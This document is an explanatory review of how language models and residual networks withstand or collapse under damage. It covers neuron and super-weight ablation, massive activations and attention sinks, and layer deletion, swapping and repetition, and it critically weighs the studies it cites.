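Removing a neuron is a larger change than removing a single weight, because a neuron has many weights. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of randomly chosen neurons from image classifiers. They trained some of the networks on correct labels and others on shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing each image. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals. Among networks of the same design trained on correct labels, those that did better on new images also withstood more removals.

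The same architecture can be robust or fragile depending on what it has learned. Morcos and colleagues suggested that a network that memorizes its training data relies on more of its internal directions, so fewer can be removed without harm. They also found that neurons that responded strongly to one class of image were no more important than the rest, so a neuron whose role is easy to describe isn't necessarily essential to the network.

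Large language models also withstand the removal of random neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that removing up to 1,000 random neurons from three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters raised perplexity gradually and modestly, over ten trials per model. In the same study, removing just three to seven deliberately selected neurons destroyed each model's performance.

### Collapse after a few chosen neurons

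The study finds these neurons in two stages. It first feeds the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, then repeats this 100 times with heavy random noise added to the input, and ranks the neurons by how much the noise changes their output on average. In the second stage, it sets the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

A "neuron" here is any single output of a weight matrix. Most of the critical neurons are outputs of the down-projection, the last matrix in an MLP, so each is one of the numbers the MLP adds to the residual stream. They are mainly in the early and late layers.

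All 21 models tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, reached the threshold. The number of neurons needed ranged from 3 to 45, with a median of 5, and showed no clear relationship to model size:

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
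| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.4 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

"Collapse" covers very different outcomes here. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is at most a few hundred thousand in these models. Gemma-7B's perplexity was far higher than that, so it must have assigned almost no probability to the correct tokens. Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity rose about 14-fold, which is serious but only just past the threshold for collapse.

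The counts are also upper limits. The search removes neurons in ranked order, so it can include some that contribute nothing, and a smaller set might exist.

The largest Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models all scored zero on seven benchmarks after the removals. On at least one of these benchmarks, a multiple-choice test, answers count only in an exact sentence format, so a model that can't write coherent sentences scores zero even if it keeps other abilities. This test is much harsher than the one on which OLMo-7B kept 60.5% accuracy without its two critical weights.

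The decline is usually sudden. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, has three critical neurons. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one of them removed and 0.46 with two removed, which still made it the most likely answer. With all three removed, the probability fell to 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher.

Removing some of a model's critical neurons does far less damage than removing all of them. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four critical neurons and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Removing any one of them raises perplexity to at most 18.5, and removing any three raises it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raises it to 1.6 million. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, removing the worst set of three raises perplexity from 13.5 to 30.2, and removing all four raises it to 387,000. The four neurons seem to substitute for one another,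 so any one of them is nearly enough.

Importance scores based on testing one component at a time would miss such a group, as would most random removals. If each neuron in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an independent 10% chance of removal, all four neurons in the group would be removed together in one trial in 10,000.

How many neurons must be removed to severely damage a model depends on how the search ranks them. When neurons were ranked by the size of their output or by their gradient (the slope of the perplexity with respect to that output), removing even 1,000 of them did only modest damage to the three largest models. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found a similar contrast between two models that describe images. LLaVA-1.5-7B collapsed after losing four or five neurons in its language component. InstructBLIP,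 also with seven billion parameters, collapsed only after losing 1,200 to 10,600, depending on what the images showed.

Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by output size alone but InstructBLIP's by output size multiplied by gradient, so their results don't establish that InstructBLIP is hundreds of times more robust. InstructBLIP's language component is also a fine-tuned version of Llama, a family in which one weight can be critical, so a different search might find a much smaller set of critical neurons. In both models, damage to the image-processing components impaired the descriptions but left the language intact.

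### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that a single weight can be critical. They call such weights super weights. In Llama-7B, they compared removing one super weight with removing 7,000 of the other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight:

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
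| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Removing the super weight shifts the model's predictions towards common words and punctuation. After the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, the probability of a comma rose about tenfold.

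Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and the largest number was six. All were in down-projections, usually in early layers. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions didn't change their positions.

In their 2026 replication, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed weights at these positions in the five models that collapsed. They also ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in its internal signals. Nine weights produced these spikes for every passage, so the spikes don't depend on an unusual input.

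The five models that kept working had instead lost their two largest down-projection weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of these models, have a size of 1.20, compared with only 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so size alone doesn't identify a critical weight.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse isn't universal across language models, but their null results don't show that the five models lack critical components. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* tested three of the same models, two of them in versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, and all three collapsed after losing 4 to 11 neurons. The two largest weights, which Subramanian and colleagues removed, may have been the wrong ones, or two may have been too few. In the Llama 3.2 models, even removing three of the four critical neurons had little effect.

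In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) scored each weight in Llama-3.2-3B by −gₖθₖ, the slope term that Optimal Brain Damage drops. After training, the slopes on a particular task usually aren't near zero, even if the slopes of the average training loss are. Removing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, or one in every two million, brought the model's performance close to zero on most of their tests of coding, math and common sense. The damage appeared much more slowly when they chose the same number of weights by size or by gradient alone.

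Their score is better at measuring how sensitive the model is to a weight than at predicting how the loss will change when that weight is removed. By the formula, removing a weight with a very negative score should lower the loss, but removing many such weights also ruined the model. The formula uses the slope of the loss, which describes only small changes, and setting a weight to zero isn't a small change. Most of the weights they removed were in the last layers, whereas super weights are usually in early ones, so the two methods may be finding different weak points.

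Mistral-7B fails completely when it loses one particular weight, called a super weight, so removing half its weights at random has a 50% chance of making it fail through that weight alone. Random removal is likely to miss a super weight only when it removes few weights. Magnitude pruning keeps super weights because they are large, and Wanda gives them high scores because their inputs are large too. A network can therefore keep working after either method removes half its weights, even if losing a single super weight would make it fail.

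### Why one weight can matter so much

In Llama models, an MLP computes two sets of numbers from its input, lightly adjusts one set, and multiplies the two together. The down-projection then mixes these products to form the MLP's output. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how this produces extreme values in Llama 2 7B. In one early MLP, the two numbers that form certain products respond to almost the same direction in the input. Each of these products therefore behaves like a square, so doubling the input's strength along that direction quadruples the product. An unusually large weight in the down-projection then amplifies the product further.

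Only a few tokens have an input that points in this direction, including the first token of the text and, in some models, the first full stop or line break. At those tokens, the MLP writes a very large value into the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured these "massive activations" at up to about 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. Yu and colleagues found that removing Llama-7B's super weight reduces the corresponding activation by 75%.

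The residual connections then carry the number forward. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same position in the stream, so the number stays almost constant until one or a few layers near the end add a value of similar size and opposite sign.

In between, every layer rescales each token's stream to a fixed length before using it. If one of the stream's 4,096 values in LLaMA2-7B is 2,600 and the others are about 0.2, the others have a combined length of only about 13. Rescaling shrinks the others almost to zero, so the layer receives nearly the same input at this token whatever the text is about.

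Attention layers come to depend on this constant. For each token, an attention layer divides a fixed total of attention among that token and the earlier ones, and adds in information from each in proportion to the attention it gets. In LLaMA2-7B, starting in the layer after massive activations appear, most of the attention goes to the tokens that have them. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Because a sink carries almost no information about the text, attention to it adds little but a constant. Without the massive activations, that attention would have to go to other tokens, and the layer would mix in information that it normally leaves out.

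To test how later layers depend on the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed these values at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. Setting four values of ordinary size to zero also did no harm.

These four numbers therefore have to be large for the model to work, but they don't have to vary. They carry almost no information about the text, and setting them to zero does damage because later layers adapted to a constant input during training. Removing a component can thus ruin a model or leave it unharmed, depending on whether the experimenter replaces the component's output with zero or with its average.

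Massive activations explain only part of the damage from losing a super weight. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight from Llama-7B but restored the large activation, the model recovered about 42% of its lost accuracy. Perplexity fell only from 1,211 to 721, which reverses about a tenth of the increase in loss. The 42% may be too high, because two of the seven task scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The super weight acts on every token, so restoring one activation doesn't restore its other effects.

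The mechanism also varies between architectures. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the attention sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Based on experiments that fix the three main positions in each model at zero or at their median, it concludes that the causal role of massive activations depends on the architecture.

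*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces sinks to the layer where massive activations begin. Eliminating the sinks worsened performance, but moderately weakening them improved it.

Language models can work without this weak point. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the design, including where the network rescales its signals, and could suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with an explicit constant in their attention layers didn't develop massive activations. The critical weights in existing models are therefore probably a side effect of training models with the standard design.

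Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the most capable language models, may be less vulnerable to the removal of a single weight. They replace each large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to several open models.

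In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for critical single weights in four such models. Removing the candidates made Qwen3-MoE write nonsense, but the other three models stayed coherent. Qwen3-MoE's critical weights were in three experts that earlier work had identified as critical. Wesel suggests that most of these models spread their tokens more evenly among experts during training, which would keep any one weight from becoming indispensable.

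However, the three negative results are weak evidence. Large spikes remained in the models' internal signals after the removals, so the search may have missed the weights that cause them. The search also covered only single weights in the down-projections, so it would have missed a group of weights that can substitute for one another.

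## Deleting, swapping and repeating whole layers

From here on, "layer" means a whole transformer block, and "window" means a run of consecutive layers. Deleting a layer from the middle of a large model removes millions of weights, but it usually does far less damage than zeroing a single super weight.

### Deleting and swapping

Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. They deleted each layer in turn, swapped each pair of adjacent layers, and ran every altered model on a million tokens of text. When the change was away from the ends of the network, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's for 72–95% of tokens.

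Even with 95% agreement, the text can be quite different. If every token had an independent 5% chance of changing, a 100-token answer would be identical less than 1% of the time. But a changed token isn't necessarily worse, so agreement probably understates how well the altered models work.

Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, made the models spread their probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, and that every later layer was trained on a residual stream that already contained the first layer's output. Swapping the last two layers was similarly catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions after the same swap.

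GPT-2 was also more robust overall. Lad and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it was trained with dropout, which probably encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of the network at each training step. GPT-2's layers also hold fewer weights, so each deletion removes less. Models with more layers were more robust too, which makes sense, since one layer is 8% of the depth of the smallest GPT-2 but 2% of the largest. The two families differ in several ways, so the experiments can't separate these causes.

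In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one. To see why, suppose that two consecutive layers add f(x) and g(x) to the stream. If both additions are small, the stream after the two layers is approximately

$$\begin{aligned}\text{normal order:}\quad & x+f+g+g'f\\ \text{swapped:}\quad & x+f+g+f'g\\ f\text{ deleted:}\quad & x+g\end{aligned}$$

where g′f is the change in g's output that results from f having acted first. A swap keeps both contributions and alters only the interaction between them, while a deletion loses one contribution entirely. For example, let the stream be the single number 1, let f add 10% of whatever it receives, and let g always add 0.2. The normal order gives 1.3 and the swapped order 1.32, but deleting f gives 1.2 and deleting g gives 1.1.

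Lad and colleagues take the small effect of swapping layers as evidence that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. By the calculation above, the effect would be small even if the operations didn't fully commute, as long as each layer's output depended only weakly on what its neighbour had just added.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. They also trained a simple "translator" for each layer, which converts the residual stream at that layer into a prediction of the next token. In Pythia 12B, a translator trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest rise in loss, and worked less well at more distant ones. Neighbouring layers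 therefore seem to store information in nearly the same form, which changes gradually with depth.

The residual connections give information many routes through the network, but they don't guarantee tolerance to reordering. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) swapped middle layers in several models that all apply 24 layers in sequence. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters withstood the swaps fairly well. A model trained from the start to run the same four layers six times lost much more on tests of word prediction and of tracking the values of variables. Another model, which has four separate layers at each end and repeats four layers only in the middle, was about as robust as the ordinary one. All these models have residual connections, so the difference must come from how they share weights across depth and what they learn as a result.

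### Four proposed stages of inference

Lad and colleagues combined their deletions and swaps with measurements of intact models to propose that language models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization, in the first layers | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Changes to the first layer are catastrophic, and early attention focuses more on nearby tokens |
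| Feature engineering, up to about the middle | Builds up information about meaning | Intermediate predictions barely approach the final one, although other researchers can read facts and concepts from these layers |
| Prediction ensembling, from about the middle | Turns this information into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening, in the last layers | Removes leftover information and unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

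There is good evidence that the ends of the network differ from the middle, but much weaker evidence for exactly four stages. The deletions and swaps show a fragile start, a tolerant middle and, in Pythia, a fragile end, but no boundary halfway through the middle.

That boundary rests mostly on two trends. Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through. Over the same layers, the intermediate predictions approach the final one. Lad and colleagues identified these neurons from their weights, but didn't test whether removing them stops the predictions from improving. They also trained simple classifiers to predict from the neurons' activity whether the next token would end in "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one. So the information is spread over many neurons, but this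 doesn't show that the model combines them by anything like a vote.

Another problem with the claim that the first half makes little progress towards a prediction is that it relies on the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the stream partway through, skipping the remaining layers. Belrose and colleagues found that this method can fail because the form of the information changes between layers. On one example text, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but the translators did. The translators' predictions also tended to improve smoothly from layer to layer. Some of the apparent lack of progress may therefore be an artefact of the logit lens.

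The last stage is the hardest to characterize. In some Pythia models, predictions become less certain in the final layers, which is the opposite of sharpening. Lad and colleagues suggest that these layers are correcting overconfidence, but a hypothesis that lets the last stage make predictions either more or less certain is difficult to refute. They call their evidence tentative, and acknowledge that the stages overlap and that averages over many tokens may hide differences between kinds of token.

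### Running some layers twice

A network that still works with a middle layer missing or out of order might also work with one repeated. An early hint came from Goliath-120b, which a user called Alpindale assembled in 2023 from overlapping stretches of two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. The output of layer 16 of one model goes into layer 8 of the other. No layer had received input from a later one during training, but the combined model still wrote coherent text.

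This led Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, to try repeating layers within a single model. Ng ran the experiments in 2024 but described them only in March 2026. They used Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, numbered 0 to 79. For each choice of i and j, the altered model runs layers 0 to j − 1, jumps back to layer i, and continues to the end, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. There are 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 such choices, or 3,241 configurations with the original.

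Full benchmarks on every configuration would have taken years on Ng's two graphics cards, so Ng scored each one with two small probes. The first had 16 arithmetic questions, such as finding the cube root of a 14-digit number, which the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Near misses earned partial credit. The second described social situations and asked the model to rate how strongly a character would feel certain emotions, from 0 to 100.

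The best configuration ran layers 45 to 51 twice. Ng applied it to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted the result to a public leaderboard of open models, where it took first place. Ng reports the improvements as percentages of the original scores, which makes them look large: the gain on MuSR is 17.72%. Converted to points, the results are:

| Benchmark | Original | Layers 45–51 run twice | Change in points |
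| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.6 | 80.0 | −1.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 57.3 | 58.8 | +1.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 36.0 | 39.0 | +2.9 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 17.5 | 17.9 | +0.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 20.1 | 23.7 | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 49.0 | 49.2 | +0.2 |
| Average | 43.6 | 44.8 | +1.1 |

Other choices did serious damage. Some altered models got stuck repeating themselves, and one filled pages with "hahaha". Repeating a single middle layer almost always made Qwen2-72B worse. Ng concluded that the model's middle layers form circuits of several layers that work in sequence, so repeating layers helps only if the whole circuit is repeated.

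Ng's later results don't fit this idea well. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng reran the search on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers, and retested the leading configurations on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenarios. Each of the two tests was scored from 0 to 1. The best configuration repeated eight layers and raised the sum of the two scores by 0.129. Repeating layer 33 alone raised it by 0.112, or 87% as much. If the gain required repeating a complete circuit, that circuit would be little more than one layer long.

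Ng also suggests that the middle layers tolerate repetition because they share a format that doesn't depend on the language, so the output of one could serve as input to an earlier one. Ng tested Qwen3.5-27B on a fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. From about layer 10 to layer 50, the internal state for a sentence was closer to that of its translation than to that of the other sentence in the same language. The idea is plausible and agrees with Belrose and colleagues' translators, but four sentences are very little evidence. Some of the contrast also comes from the calculation. Ng subtracted the average of the four states from each, so the resulting states must add up to zero. If translations have similar states, those for the fact and the poetry then have to point in opposite directions.

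### Why repetition overshoots

Two other groups found that simply repeating layers makes models worse. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran a block of consecutive layers in Gemma 2 2B three times, testing every possible block. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, every altered version did worse than the original, and some fell almost to chance.

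Chen, Li and colleagues reported in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (May 2026) that naive looping, or feeding the output of a window of layers straight back into it, usually degrades performance. Four passes through a window of Qwen3-0.6B lowered average accuracy by 10.21 points and raised perplexity on a word-prediction test from about 13 to 1,054. Six passes in Qwen3-1.7B lowered average accuracy by 17.71 points.

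They explain the damage by comparing a window with one step of a numerical method. Let g(x) be the stream after it has passed through the window, and let F(x) = g(x) − x be what the window added. One pass therefore computes

$$x_1 = x_0 + F(x_0)$$

Now imagine a point that moves through space with velocity F(x), so that

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=F(x)$$

Euler's method approximates this motion by assuming that the velocity stays constant for a short time h, which gives

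$$x(t+h)\approx x(t)+h\,F(x(t))$$

With h = 1, this is exactly one pass through the window. A normal pass therefore moves the stream from time 0 to approximately time 1, and the later layers were trained on streams from time 1. K full passes move the stream to time K, and when K > 1, the later layers were not trained on streams from that time.

To do more computation and still arrive at time 1, the model can take K smaller steps of size 1/K:

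$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\tfrac1K F(x_k)=\left(1-\tfrac1K\right)x_k+\tfrac1K g(x_k)$$

Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1, and F(x) = 0.2x. A normal pass gives 1.2. Two full passes give 1.44, but two half-steps give 1.21. With more and smaller steps, the result approaches e^0.2, about 1.221, so it always stays close to the 1.2 that the later layers were trained on.

The same equations connect repetition to deletion. If F changes little between passes, deleting a window removes about F from the stream, and running it twice adds about F. The two changes are about equal in size and opposite in direction, so it makes sense that the middle layers are the best place for both.

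Chen and colleagues illustrate overshoot with a tiny network whose stream has two dimensions. Its error rises from 0.015 to 335 with eight full passes, and only to 1.04 with eight small steps. Small steps therefore prevent nearly all the damage, but the error is still higher than in the unmodified network.

In real language models they can be slightly better. Chen and colleagues took two half-steps through windows of different lengths near the middle of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, and averaged accuracy over 16 tests:

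| Layers in the window | Change in average accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 (all) | −27.73 |

Since every row uses half-steps, smaller steps alone don't make long windows safe. The drift between layers probably explains why. After the first half-step, the stream is an even mixture of the window's input and output, and this mixture goes back into the window's first layer. In a short window, the input and output have nearly the same form, so the mixture does too. When the window is the whole network, the input is a bare embedding and the output is almost a finished prediction, so their mixture is unlike anything any layer was trained to process.

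The Euler account explains the harm from full passes better than it explains the gain from half-steps. If the gain came from following the curve more accurately, more accurate numerical methods should do even better. Chen and colleagues tried three (midpoint, Heun and fourth-order Runge–Kutta) on the four-layer window. All three scored 0.65 to 0.92 points below half-steps and slightly below the unaltered model. There is also no clear reason for a more exact result to suit the later layers better, because they learned from the result of one coarse step.

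Repeating a window of layers poses an additional difficulty in mixture-of-experts models, because each layer's input is slightly different on the second pass and the layer may send a token to different experts. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating each layer before moving on to the next, instead of repeating the whole window. In Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, repeating the whole window lowered the GPQA score by 2.00 points, while repeating layer by layer raised it by 0.90.

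### Reconciling the gains and the losses

Ng also fed a window's output straight back into it, without smaller steps, and the model improved. This is probably partly because Ng ran the window only twice, which overshoots by about one F. The large losses came from three to six passes, which overshoot by two to five F. In a Hacker News discussion of *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng said that adding the same block more than once didn't help.

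A direct comparison at two passes would settle this, but Chen and colleagues report it inconsistently. One of their tables lists a gain of 0.51 points from two full passes, but they write in a caption that naive looping makes the model steadily worse. Another table lists the same 0.51 for half-steps, so the first entry may be a mistake.

Model size probably matters too. Ng's seven layers are 9% of the depth of Qwen2-72B, while four layers are 14% of Qwen3-1.7B. If each layer of a deeper model changes the stream less, repeating a few of them overshoots less. Ng never found a window that helped across tasks in smaller models, which is consistent with this.

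The two claims also describe different things. Chen and colleagues say that naive looping usually does harm, and Ng reports the best of 3,240 attempts. Even if every repetition were slightly harmful, measurement error would make some of them look good. Suppose no repetition had any real effect and the error in the probe score had a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 3,240 independent scores would still show an apparent gain of about 0.07. (Overlapping windows have related scores, so the real figure would be lower.)

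This bias inflates the winning window's probe score but not its leaderboard scores, because Ng didn't use those benchmarks in the search. The leaderboard result is therefore a fair test, but it covers only one window in one model. The average gain was 1.1 points, with no estimate of error.

Ng's results on Qwen3.5-27B suggest how large the bias can be. The best configuration in the search gained 0.240 on the small probes, but none of the 397 leading configurations gained more than 0.129 on the larger question sets. The small probes could also miss a good configuration. In the search, repeating a single layer never raised the social scenarios score by more than 0.013, yet repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.095 on the larger set. This difference is so large that the small and large question sets may differ in more than size, or Ng may have scored them differently.

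Chen and colleagues had the same problem. Two windows raised the average over their 16 tests by 1.33 and 0.92 points but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a separate test with about 14,000 questions, by 1.21 and 1.38 points. Their largest gain, 2.64 points for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, is probably also too high. They say their method needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, but an appendix describes a search over about 720 combinations of model, benchmark and settings, and the window often differs between benchmarks.

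Their test on Qwen3-30B-A3B is more convincing because they fixed a three-layer window in advance. Half-steps improved all eight accuracy scores in the main comparison, by 0.19 to 1.14 points. But the appendix lists a 1.51-point drop on another benchmark and omits benchmarks where neither of the two versions they tried helped. So the typical effect is probably smaller than the eight gains suggest.

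Lys and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they averaged the stream after an ordinary pass with the streams after extra passes, which, like taking smaller steps, keeps the result closer to its usual value. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on math problems rose from 25.0% to 26.0%, with a standard error of 1.2 points, and most of their other gains were also within the margin of error. Llama 3 8B did better on some tests and worse on others. Random noise of the same size usually left scores level or slightly lower, so the direction of the extra pass seems to matter, not just the presence of a change.

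The location of the best windows is more consistent than the size of the gains. Ng's window in Qwen2-72B lies between 56% and 65% of the way through the network. Chen and colleagues found that the best windows in seven of nine models were centred between 45% and 60%, and Lys and colleagues' windows fell between about 40% and 60%. Separate searches in different models would be unlikely to agree like this if their results were only noise.

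*Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) reports that duplicating the initial layers once or twice often improves performance significantly, whereas repeating the very first layers lowered arithmetic scores in Ng's experiments. The two results don't directly conflict, because Eyal and colleagues duplicated only the attention layers, not the MLPs.

### Models that grow during training

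Some models benefit much more from repeating layers because they were grown during training. Researchers grow a model by training a shallow network, inserting copies of its middle layers, and training it further, often repeating the last two steps several times. The copies' weights are trained separately from the originals', so the finished model has as many layers as an ordinary one and no shared weights, but it takes only about 80% as much computation to train.

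Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary model with models grown by MIDAS, which duplicates the middle block of four layers, and LIDAS, which duplicates layers at the exact middle. Repeating a four-layer window in the middle of a grown model raised its accuracy on a word-copying task to as much as twice the original level, but the ordinary model rarely improved. Growing the model also helped without repetition. At 1.7 billion parameters, the LIDAS model averaged 48.0% on a group of simple reasoning tasks that includes word copying, compared with 34.6% for the ordinary model.

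During training, growth exposes these models to something close to running the same layer twice. Just after a window of layers is duplicated, the second copy receives the output of an identical first copy. Training then continues, so the copies and all the layers after them adapt to this arrangement. Ordinary training does not prepare a layer to receive its own output.

The finished models still show signs of this history. In the LIDAS model, the attention layers' contribution rises and falls in a cycle of four layers, the same length as the duplicated blocks. Models that repeat a four-layer block throughout training have the same cycle. In both kinds of model, the stream also grows more slowly with depth than in an ordinary model. If each window adds less to the stream, an extra pass should overshoot less, but Kapl and colleagues didn't test whether this explains the gain.

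Growth doesn't remove the limit on repetition. The first extra pass brought most of the improvement, accuracy usually peaked at two extra passes, and further passes often lowered it. Overshoot would produce this pattern if each extra pass helps less than the one before but keeps moving the stream further from its expected state.

Ordinary models can also learn to use repeated layers. Kapl and colleagues trained the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model with one middle window running twice during the last 15% of its training. It then scored 12.6% on a set of school math problems, compared with 10.6% after the same training without repetition. The LIDAS model improved from 13.3% to 17.4%. Before this training, three extra passes noticeably worsened the ordinary model's performance on a variable-tracking task. Afterwards, they helped slightly, even though the model had trained with only one extra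 pass.

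## Why the rest of the network absorbs damage

The residual connection carries information past a deleted block, but this doesn't explain why the later blocks can still use that information. In ordinary training, they never receive a stream with one block's contribution missing.

### Many paths

Written out in full, a residual network with three blocks computes

$$x_3 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2\big(x_0+f_1(x_0)\big) + f_3\big(x_0+f_1(x_0)+f_2(x_0+f_1(x_0))\big)$$

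At each block, information can go through f or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes the half of those paths that go through its f. A plain chain of layers has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested plain and residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They gave the plain network 15 layers of equal width so that they could remove any layer and join its neighbours. Removing any one layer lowered the network's accuracy to chance. The residual network had 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, and deleting one block usually made no noticeable difference. Deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image did modest harm.

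They then deleted several blocks at random. With ten gone, only about one path in a thousand remained, but the error rate rose only from about 6% to around 20%. With 20 gone, performance dropped severely. Error also rose smoothly as they shuffled more of the blocks. An ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, also gets worse smoothly as it loses members, so they concluded that residual networks behave like ensembles.

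Not all paths matter equally. Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the training signal reaches the first layer through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. Deletion spares short paths more than long ones. Their formula gives these survival rates for the 54-block network:

| Blocks on the path | Paths left after 1 deletion | After 10 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
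| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |

An ensemble can lose most of its members and still work if the remaining ones are good by themselves, but the paths of a residual network aren't separate networks. Block 2 receives x₀ + f₁(x₀) as a single sum, and because f₂ isn't linear, its output doesn't split into one part for each path. The paths also share weights, as *On residual network depth* (2025) points out, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble. Counting paths also treats all blocks alike. Deleting either the first block or a middle block of a language model removes half the paths, but usually only deleting the first block is catastrophic.

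*Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the ensemble idea directly by running all 256 combinations of the eight blocks in ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 10,000 images. If the network were an average of its subnetworks, averaging the 256 outputs would reproduce its predictions, but the average matched the full network's top answer for only 0.6% of images. For ResNet-34, which has 16 blocks, the figure was 2.5%.

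This test is harsh because the typical subnetwork is missing half its blocks. It refutes the idea that residual networks are strict ensembles, which Veit and colleagues had already disclaimed. The strength of the interactions between blocks is more informative. For two blocks, Yan and colleagues define the interaction as the output with both, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. Blocks that contributed independently would have no interactions. Instead, summed over all groups of the same size, the interactions were largest for groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. This is partly because eight blocks can form 56 groups of five but only eight groups of one.

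Results from training shallow networks give some support to the ensemble view. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, against 6.61% and 6.37% for two 110-layer residual networks of the same size. So a shallow, wide network can be about as accurate as a deep one, but the deep one may still work differently.

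### Refining a shared estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, asked how a layer could work in many different subnetworks when each gives it a different input. They proposed that neighbouring blocks all estimate the same features, with the first block making a rough estimate and the later ones refining it. Deleting a block would then make the estimate less accurate but leave it in a form that the next block can use.

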